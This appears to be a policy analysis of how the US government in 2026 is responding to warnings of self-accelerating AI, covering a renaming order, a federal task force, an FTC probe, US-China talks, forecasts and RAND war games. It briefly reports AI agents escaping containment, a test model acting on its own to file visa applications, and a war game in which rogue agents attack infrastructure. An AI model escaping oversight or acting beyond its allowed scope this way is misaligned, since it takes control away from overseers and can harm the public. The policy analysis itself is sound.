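On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". He said the old name no longer adequately described what the technology could do, and that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" that name in any applicable setting. Agencies need not change old regulations or contracts. The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

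Trump told reporters that artificial intelligence sounded "like fake news", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Hindustan Times describes the order as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails and 73% opposed a new data centre in their community. The new name has not caught on so far. In a poll mentioned by Crowell & Moring, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

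The order changes no rule about how companies build AI, but it could make a warning harder to express. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, but Trump gave "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Even a spam filter meets that definition. If a laboratory told an agency that it expected to have superintelligence within a year, an official who followed the order literally could think it meant the kind of software the government already uses.

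Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress that reflects the capabilities of today's best systems. A narrower definition could restore some of the distinction between ordinary chatbots and systems that build their own successors, but it could also worsen the confusion if Congress put both in the same legal category.

### What is the Super Intelligence Force for?

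On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes its purpose as "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans and improving their lives. Its leaders were to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

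| Member | Other post | Role in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; helps lead the working group on the Accord |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense | Vice chair; builds the system for reporting incidents |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Vice chair |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Member |
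| Pete Hegseth | Secretary of defense | Member |
| David Sacks | Former White House adviser on AI | Outside participant |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state | Outside participant |

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started a 120-day period, which ends on 12 February 2027. By then the members must send Trump a report on the risks of AI. Hindustan Times lists cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation among the report's subjects.

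The members also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability".

The charter's most important idea is a possible legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, though members only have to consider it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is building a system through which laboratories can report such incidents. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but a White House account of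 the meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

Michael is an awkward choice because Anthropic, the laboratory that has reported the most about its own acceleration, would have to send its next report to people who fought it in court. Michael handled the Pentagon's talks with the company before Hegseth, who is also a member of the Force, declared it a supply chain risk. Clayton may be easier to approach. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows the kind of filing in which Anthropic made its November declaration. He has said he expects the rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

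Democrats doubted that the Force would achieve much. Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Still, the Action Plan had given no one the job of receiving a warning, and the Force's leaders can now take one directly to the president.

### What is the FTC investigating?

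The FTC has taken a tougher approach. Its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public on 30 September, the day after the Accord, but had begun weeks earlier. According to AI Central, the commission's staff are examining how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed after several incidents. The staff plan to issue civil investigative demands, which are court-enforceable orders to hand over documents or answer questions. They also plan to compel testimony, including from METR, which had audited some of the incidents.

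The FTC investigation is the only part of the federal response that lets officials force a laboratory to answer. But it concerns past conduct, and the FTC's main power is over unfair or deceptive business practices. A laboratory that honestly disclosed that its AI was building its own successors, and kept every promise to its customers, might not be breaking any rule the commission enforces.

This could encourage or discourage future warnings. Companies that fear an investigation have a reason to report problems early and truthfully, as the Force demanded, but also to write less down. Outside evaluators may become more cautious if their notes can end up in a federal case. Ferguson, who leads the FTC and helps lead the Force, has already described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, so he might read a warning from Anthropic as a business strategy first.

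### Do any of these documents cover AI that builds AI?

None of the documents below appears to name automated AI research or a slowdown, although these were at the centre of Amodei's essay.

| Document | Automated AI research | Slowing down | Closest subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Monitoring models' capabilities during training |
| The renaming order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Rapidly advancing capabilities", as a reason for the new name |
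| The Force's charter, as reported | Not among the listed subjects | Not among the listed subjects | A possible legal duty to report incidents |
| The request to the science advisers | Not named as an area | Not named as an area | "Model control and accountability" |

Despite the gaps, a company could add AI research to the capabilities it monitors, because the Accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats only as examples. The science advisers could also reasonably decide that a report on control of models must discuss models that design other models. Their report is the most likely place for the issue to enter official policy.

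The possible duty to report incidents is less promising, even if Congress enacts it. It would reportedly cover breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. If a laboratory's agents designed 90% of its experiments last month, up from 40% in the spring, and none of them broke a rule, the laboratory would have nothing to report.

### What did the companies agree to in December?

On 3 December, about three weeks after Anthropic declared a dramatic acceleration, members of the Force met the six signatories to set dates. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors, and announce how they planned to introduce controls that stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards in place and would "aim" to have an independent board committee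 meet to review their compliance with the Accord.

These dates make the Accord more meaningful, because outsiders can now check whether each company has hired an auditor. But an auditor hired on the last day of December would have only a month to examine the company before the board committee met. The minimum standards, which the companies will write themselves, are due on the same day as the review, so some committees may have to judge compliance with standards that have only just taken effect.

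The dates fall before the Force's report is due, so its members could use the results. If several companies missed a deadline, the case for a legal duty would be stronger. The commitments the White House announced did not include any measure of how much research AI was doing.

### What had AI discovered about encryption?

Officials and companies also used the December meeting to calm fears about a different set of discoveries. The day before, the NSA had announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some of the cryptographic systems currently used to scramble private data and prove that websites are genuine. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". In a second statement, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency concluded that the discoveries did not present "an immediate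 and widespread threat".

Nobody has officially named the affected systems. According to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws and that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, was not affected. Anthropic had separately announced a finding about newer encryption methods on 30 November, but both the company and outside experts thought it had little practical effect. Many cryptographers concluded that the NSA was worried about something other than this finding.

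According to *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), Reuters could not reconcile the two official descriptions. They may be compatible, because the second statement denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. A flaw could be dangerous today but confined to a rarely used system, or it could affect a common system but take attackers years to exploit. Even a slow threat can justify quick action. The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later, according to the Associated Press's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). A secret that has to last ten years is already at risk if a spy can copy it today and decrypt it in five.

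The public still received mixed signals. Late on 2 December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies urged every organisation to move "as soon as possible" to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to resist future quantum computers. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". The next day OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined officials in repeating that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

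This was a real warning about what AI research had produced, and officials responded quickly. They assessed the discoveries with the companies, and the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to new encryption. Trump had already ordered a faster transition in June. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the three agencies expect criminals and foreign adversaries to gain the same AI capabilities and want the country's defences ready first.

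*Arsonists At The Party*, an angry opinion piece in Eurasia Review, compares the AI companies to arsonists who warn the owner that the sprinklers are broken. It argues that the companies will impose huge costs on everyone who uses the internet, while officials leave the source of the danger alone. The comparison is unfair to the companies because these flaws existed before any AI found them, and a hostile government might have found them first. The criticism of officials is fairer. The agencies cited the speed of AI's progress as a reason to upgrade encryption faster, but did not raise the possibility of slowing AI down to allow more time for the upgrade.

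## Would Washington slow down together with China?

Officials who oppose slowing AI down usually say China would keep developing it, as Vance told Douthat in 2025. If that is the real obstacle, they ought to welcome a slowdown that included China. Washington's dealings with Beijing since late 2024 are a test of whether they would.

### What did Biden and Xi agree in 2024?

On 16 November 2024, three days before the USCC called for a race to AGI, President Biden met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Lima. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment on its own in its 2022 nuclear strategy, so the agreement required no new concession from Biden.

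Neither country can easily check that the other is keeping the Lima agreement, because outsiders can't see whether a person or a program makes the final decision inside a secret command system. The agreement can work anyway, since neither side has much reason to break it. A president who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up his most important decision and gain a few minutes at most. A country that secretly kept developing AI during an agreed slowdown could gain far more. The Lima agreement is therefore good evidence that the two governments can agree to a narrow restraint, but not that they would agree to one that required them to give up a lot.

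### Does Washington reject every international rule on AI?

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to put AI under centralised control and global governance. He rejected global governance again at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he added that AI had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it".

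Kratsios and Trump objected to rules made by the UN or by large groups of countries. Washington could refuse those and still make a deal with China, the one country it treats as a rival. Trump also doesn't oppose all international verification. The day before Kratsios spoke at the UN, Trump offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). But he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition doesn't depend on China, because investors value AI companies partly on the progress they expect, and a long pause could wipe out a good deal of that value even if China paused too.

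### What did the two governments set up in September 2026?

Biden's officials held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. The first round under Trump took place in September 2026, as part of the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the round.

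Late on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that China confirmed the channel the next day.

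Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and gets into the computers of a Chinese hospital. The company has to notice and tell Washington. Officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and someone has to know whom to call in Beijing. The Chinese official who takes the call then has to judge whether the intrusion was an accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other.

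The United States has no such federal rule, though the Super Intelligence Force is considering one. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave no start date for the alert channel with China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

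Even with a working channel, Washington might not warn China of self-accelerating AI. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could include unexpected behaviour during AI research, which comes close to covering self-acceleration. But self-acceleration need not involve any accident. American officials would also have a strong reason to withhold the news, because it could prompt China to steal the model or speed up its own work.

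Bessent was more ambitious for the dialogue and expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of that round, so it is unclear whether it took place.

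Bessent is one of the officials who reportedly take AI risks seriously, and he meets his Chinese counterpart often. But because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented American chips. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

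The promise covers much more than the nuclear agreement of 2024, but it is less firm. VOA did not find it in any written statement released after the talks, and no White House readout appears to set out terms on AI. Neither government has explained how the promise would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Bessent also described the rule in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". If an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones chooses the targets, the drones break the first version but perhaps not the second. The second would require the Pentagon to give up very little. Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and his department had spent much of the year fighting Anthropic over the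 company's ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi had also agreed on "joint guardrails", which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls minimum guardrails for managing AI safety. Neither government appears to have published a list of them. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the promise is too vague to show what that cooperation would involve.

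When CNBC asked how Washington could cooperate with China and still win the race, Bessent said the two were very different. On the race, he said, "We must stay ahead." The rule about military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The administration seems willing to accept such restraints because they do not limit the race. It could not treat a joint slowdown the same way, because the purpose of a slowdown would be to limit the race.

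### How far has cooperation gone?

| Level | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Officials meet to discuss risks | Reached in 2024, and again in September 2026 |
| Reporting incidents | A channel with staff, a threshold and companies that report | Agreed, with no public sign that it works |
| Shared safety measures | Both countries apply the same tests or restraints | Partly reached: two unverified promises about weapons, and a planned exchange of testing methods |
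| A verified limit on development | Both slow down, and each can check the other | Not reached, and Washington has made no public proposal |

The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026), an opinion piece from October, criticized the September deal for lacking shared standards, reporting thresholds and binding restraints. The Shenzhen understanding is a restraint, but nothing suggests it is binding. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

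Reaching a higher level would take time. The two militaries have been negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, and defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. Progress on the memorandum has been slow, partly because American officials disagree with one another, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If the two countries struggle to agree on how their ships and aircraft should avoid each other, they are unlikely to agree on inspections of AI laboratories within a few months of a warning.

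### Why would a joint slowdown need verification?

Suppose each country can either slow its work on self-accelerating AI or race. The table gives invented payoffs for the United States, and China's payoffs mirror them. Higher numbers are better. If AI gets out of control, both countries get −6, whichever one built it. The payoffs in the last two columns are averages that account for the chance of this happening.

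| | The winner always keeps control | 20% chance of losing control if anyone races | The same, but 40% if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only China races | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| **Best American choice if China slows** | Race | Slow | Slow |
| **Best American choice if China races** | Race | Race | Slow |

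If the winner always keeps control, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. They both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Promising to slow down if the other does doesn't help, because each country would do best to make the promise and then race in secret.

Inspections can change this. Let *q* be the probability that inspectors catch a secret race early enough for the other country to start racing again. The cheat gets 1 if caught in time and 4 if not, or 4 − 3*q* on average. An honest country gets 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *q* is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss many violations if they catch enough of the others early. Self-accelerating AI makes early detection harder, since a few months' head start could be enough to win.

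A 20% chance of losing control reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. That produces Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where each country will slow down only if the other does. Verification is still useful, mainly to reassure each government that the other is not racing out of fear. With these numbers, Washington should slow down if it thinks China is more than about 44% likely to be slowing down too.

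Racing might also make the danger worse. If the chance of losing control rises to 40% when both race, the United States does better by slowing down even if China doesn't. It would still want China to join, but would have no reason to make that a condition for slowing down. The result depends on the invented numbers. An official who puts the chance of losing control at 5% would conclude that racing is always better.

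Trump seems to assume that the winner keeps control. On 20 November he said, "whoever wins SI wins." A warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development would make winning look more valuable without changing that assumption. Evidence that the developers could no longer control their system would undermine it, and could make a joint slowdown attractive even to someone who cared only about American interests.

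### Could the two countries check each other?

Arms control offers a partial model for verifying a joint slowdown. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors could monitor AI in a similar way, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. They could look for large data centres and count their chips.

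It would be much harder to see what the chips are doing. The same machines can answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated research in the afternoon. To verify a limit on self-accelerating AI, inspectors would need records of how companies use their computing power, and probably access to some of their staff. Each government would fear that the other's inspectors were stealing secrets. Triolo raised a milder version of this problem, saying that the incident channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

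### Is China the real obstacle?

No American official appears to have publicly offered to slow down if China did. Diplomats could have explored the idea in private, and a government may not want to reveal its terms before negotiations start. Still, Trump has had plenty of chances to raise it in his three meetings with Xi in 2026, and he expects to see him again in Miami in December.

Officials have also weakened their own objection by claiming a large American lead. Trump said in November that the United States led in AI "by a lot", and Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. If they are right, a pause of a few months would be fairly safe even if China cheated. But CAISI estimates that the United States is six months ahead of China's best open-weight model, which makes the worry about cheating more reasonable.

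The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A joint slowdown could preserve that lead, since the country ahead when both stopped would stay ahead. But if he wants the lead to keep growing, or wants the revenue from new models, China's agreement would not be enough to persuade him to slow down.

Some of the obstacles are domestic. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, though Trump could make an informal agreement without Congress. Washington would also have to prove to Beijing that American AI companies had slowed down. Without a disclosure law or auditors who report to the government, the president would have little evidence to show Xi except the companies' word.

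## How well do these signals predict the reaction to a warning?

A forecast of Washington's reaction has to name outcomes that outsiders could recognise, so the table sorts possible reactions into three categories, judged six months after a credible warning of self-accelerating AI.

| Reaction | What outsiders would see | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | The government gives laboratories money, computing power, electricity or classified data to build better AI sooner, or starts its own programme | Permits for data centres that companies had already planned |
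| Supervise without slowing | Officials demand information, put evaluators inside laboratories or guard models against theft, while research continues at full pace | An offer of voluntary tests that no laboratory takes up |
| Slow down | At least one leading laboratory stops, delays or limits a training run or its automated research because the government asked or ordered it to | A delayed release, if the laboratory keeps using the model for research |

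Some reactions would be mixed. If officials slowed private laboratories so that a Pentagon project could use their chips, that would count as speeding up. The calculation below leaves out the possibility that a president might ignore the warning.

By this standard, the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 were mainly supervision, because both companies could keep training. The most relevant federal step since Anthropic's November declaration has been to set deadlines for audits under the Accord, the voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September. Those deadlines are also supervision, though they may not have been a response to the declaration.

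### How much do the signals change the forecast?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a forecast when new evidence arrives. For each possible reaction, a forecaster multiplies the starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that reaction were coming, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The numbers here are invented.

1. A forecaster with no opinion gives each of the three reactions a probability of one third.
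2. Officials say repeatedly that America must dominate AI. Suppose that the chance of such statements is 0.9 from a government that would speed up, 0.8 from one that would supervise and 0.6 from one that would slow down. The last figure is high because such talk is cheap, and even a president who would stop a dangerous project gains by promising to win.
3. The three figures add up to 2.3, and 0.9 divided by 2.3 is 39%. The forecast is now 39% for speeding up, 35% for supervising and 26% for slowing down.
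4. The president signs a voluntary testing order like the one of June 2026. Suppose that the chances of this are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. A government that would speed up has little interest in tests, while one that would slow down would probably want something stronger.
5. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives 0.18, 0.56 and 0.18, which is about 20%, 61% and 20%.

The statements alone change each probability by at most about seven percentage points. The order changes the forecast much more, because a government that would supervise is more than twice as likely to sign it as either of the other two types of government.

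These inputs are guesses, so they are worth changing one at a time. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Change | Speed up | Supervise | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 61% | 20% |
| A government that would slow down seldom talks about dominance (0.3 instead of 0.6) | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| A government that would speed up often signs a weak order to head off stricter rules (0.5 instead of 0.2) | 38% | 47% | 15% |
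| All three governments are equally likely to sign the order | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| The forecaster starts from 50%, 40% and 10% | 27% | 67% | 5% |

Supervision ranks first in every row except the one where the order has no value as evidence. Anyone who thinks Trump signed the order mainly to quiet his critics therefore has little reason to be reassured by the 61%.

The calculation also assumes that, for any one kind of government, the speeches make no difference to the chance of a testing order. That is unlikely, since a president who has promised dominance is probably more reluctant to sign one. If the chances of an order after such a promise fall to 0.05, 0.5 and 0.25, the forecast becomes 8%, 67% and 25%. The order is then stronger evidence that the government would not speed up, because the president signed it despite promising dominance.

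Forecasters can also go wrong by counting repeated statements as independent signals. Counting ten dominance speeches this way would give probabilities of 48%, 51% and 1%, almost ruling out a slowdown even after accounting for the testing order. The tenth speech mostly repeats the policy in the first, so it should hardly change the forecast.

This example leaves out the June restrictions, a signal that required more sacrifice than any speech. If the chances of seeing them under the three outcomes were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the original forecast would change to 5%, 67% and 27%. A cautious forecaster would choose less extreme figures, because the restrictions mostly affected customers and did little to stop research.

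### Is this administration predictable?

There are good reasons to think these signals predict the reaction to a warning. The administration's stated aim has hardly changed since January 2025, when Trump made AI dominance official policy, and he gave the Super Intelligence Force the same aim in October 2026. Fear of China has been just as constant, from Vance's answer to Douthat in 2025 to Trump's remark in November 2026 that whoever wins the race wins. The cancelled signing of May 2026 showed that technology executives have unusual access to the president, and opponents of a slowdown would probably reach him just as fast after a warning.

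The government's aim of AI dominance has stayed constant, but that is little help in predicting how it would pursue that aim after a warning, since a brief pause could also protect a large lead. Technology executives' access to the president isn't enough to predict the reaction either, because several of them now support a slowdown.

One reason to doubt that these signals predict the reaction to a warning is that the administration has changed its decisions quickly. It reversed itself on H20 sales to China within about three months, on the testing order within twelve days and on Anthropic's models within eighteen days. Even a correct forecast of its reaction in the first week after a warning could be out of date by the fourth week.

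Much has also depended on a few people. Bessent and Sacks disagreed about the testing order, and the reaction to a warning might depend on which of them spoke to the president last. Officials also leave their posts, and CAISI has changed directors more than once.

The most serious objection is that the administration's public statements about what it would do all appear to have been made when no intelligence explosion had been confirmed. Vance's "I don't know" answered a hypothetical question, and Trump's September remarks were a response to public appeals, made when outsiders had few measurements. People who have confidently ignored a risk for years sometimes act quickly once they believe in it, as many governments did in March 2020.

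These objections weaken a forecast of the details more than a forecast of the general direction. Despite its reversals, the administration has never publicly asked a laboratory to stop training. The closest it came was the June export letter, which also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A slowdown would therefore be a new kind of decision for this government, unlike more supervision.

### What have players chosen in simulated AI crises?

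Since no government has faced such a warning and confirmed it, some researchers have asked officials and experts to act out similar crises. RAND, a nonprofit research institute that often works for the Pentagon, runs a series of these exercises called "Infinite Potential". In each one, 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation, spend two hours discussing a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In many runs they play the president's most senior security advisers. Halfway through, they learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

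*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario that comes closest to a warning. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies first report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

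The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and identified sensitive or classified data that the laboratories could use, all of which would count as speeding up.

The players disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American work or hold back China's, while those who stressed safety would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

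This disagreement suggests that a president's choice of advisers could decide the reaction. But the scenario favours speeding up, because in it China moves first and the company asks for help. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made almost the opposite request.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game set in a crisis where AI is already out of control. A cyber attack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

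RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It counted 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts among the 50 players. The officials included former deputy secretaries and some political appointees then serving in the Trump administration.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so misjudging the cause in the first few days could have been disastrous. In all four runs, the players said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital against a rogue AI, and that a private channel to Beijing would help.

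The players also wanted to shut down infected machines, isolate data centres and attack the agents. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities that the players asked for, and none is a way to halt AI research at a laboratory, perhaps partly because the agents had already escaped and stopping the next training run would not have recalled them. Still, in every run at least some players wanted plans for developing AI defences faster, so even a confirmed loss of control might lead officials to ask for more AI.

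### How far does play predict conduct?

Girven, who works on this series of RAND exercises, described its goal as "not prediction but preparedness" after 52 runs of nine scenarios. The series has since grown. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds.

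Running the game more times would not remove its main differences from real life. A player who recommends a pause loses no donors, votes or share value, and gets no calls from people who object. The players only advise the president, a role nobody plays. RAND also tells players to represent the interests of an office without imitating the person who holds it. That is sensible for planning, but a forecast of this White House has to account for Trump, Sacks and Bessent as individuals.

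An older example shows how little a war game can affect even its participants. In September 1964 senior American officials, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, played Sigma II, a Pentagon war game about bombing North Vietnam. In the game, bombing failed to break the North's will to fight. Five months later Bundy recommended a sustained bombing campaign, and President Johnson began one in March 1965. Although the game was fairly accurate about what bombing would achieve, it was a poor guide to what officials would do.

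RAND's exercises are better evidence of which questions would divide a White House than of how it would answer them. Players kept returning to whether the technical claim was true, how much time was left and what China was doing, and officials would face the same questions after a real warning.

### What have presidents done when scientists warned them?

Two earlier decisions led to opposite results. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion.

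All eight advisers at the October meeting opposed a crash programme. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to promise not to build it either. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the promise. The commission then voted three to two against going ahead, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the bomb.

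On 31 January 1950 President Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes. According to one of them, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When they said yes, he replied that there was no choice. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of similar design in 1955.

The second warning concerned research that makes dangerous viruses more infectious or more deadly to learn how a pandemic might start. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and a group of scientists called for limits on this research until someone had weighed the risks. In October, the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with other funding to pause too. The pause lasted until December 2017, when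 the first Trump administration replaced it with case-by-case reviews.

The presence of a rival explains the difference between these results better than scientific agreement does. Oppenheimer's committee was unanimous and lost, while virologists argued bitterly in 2014 and the cautious side won. Truman feared that the Soviet Union would build the bomb anyway, but no country threatened to overtake the United States by making flu more contagious. The virus pause was also limited and easy to reverse, and it came after accidents that anyone could understand. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

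Self-accelerating AI looks more like the hydrogen bomb than the virus case in that the United States fears a rival, and Trump's remarks about China sound much like Truman's reasoning. AI would be even harder to restrain than the bomb, because automated research can't be seen from far away as an explosion can. Like the virus case, AI has a record of small accidents, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

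In both earlier cases the federal government paid for most of the work, so a president could stop it by withholding money. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for the riskiest virus experiments, which makes it harder to argue that he opposes every pause on principle. But private investors pay for frontier AI, so a similar order would barely affect Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Could the president legally halt or take over a training run?

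No law appears to give the president clear power to stop a private company's training run. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, reviews the emergency powers that officials might use. It also found that the AI Action Plan includes no mechanism for changing policy rapidly when a model crosses a critical threshold. The table adds the export controls that the Commerce Department has used since the report.

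| Power | What a president could try | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Make laboratories report on training and tests, as Biden did | It produces information but stops nothing |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Put government orders for computing power ahead of a laboratory's | No court has ruled on using it this way |
| Export controls | Bar foreigners, including employees, from using a model | American staff and AI agents can carry on |
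| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block foreign customers or transactions | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Emergency cybersecurity directives | Make civilian agencies disconnect a dangerous system within days | They do not bind a laboratory's own research |

A president can also declare a national emergency, which makes more than 130 other legal powers available. The declaration creates no new powers, and Congress wrote the existing ones for other kinds of emergencies.

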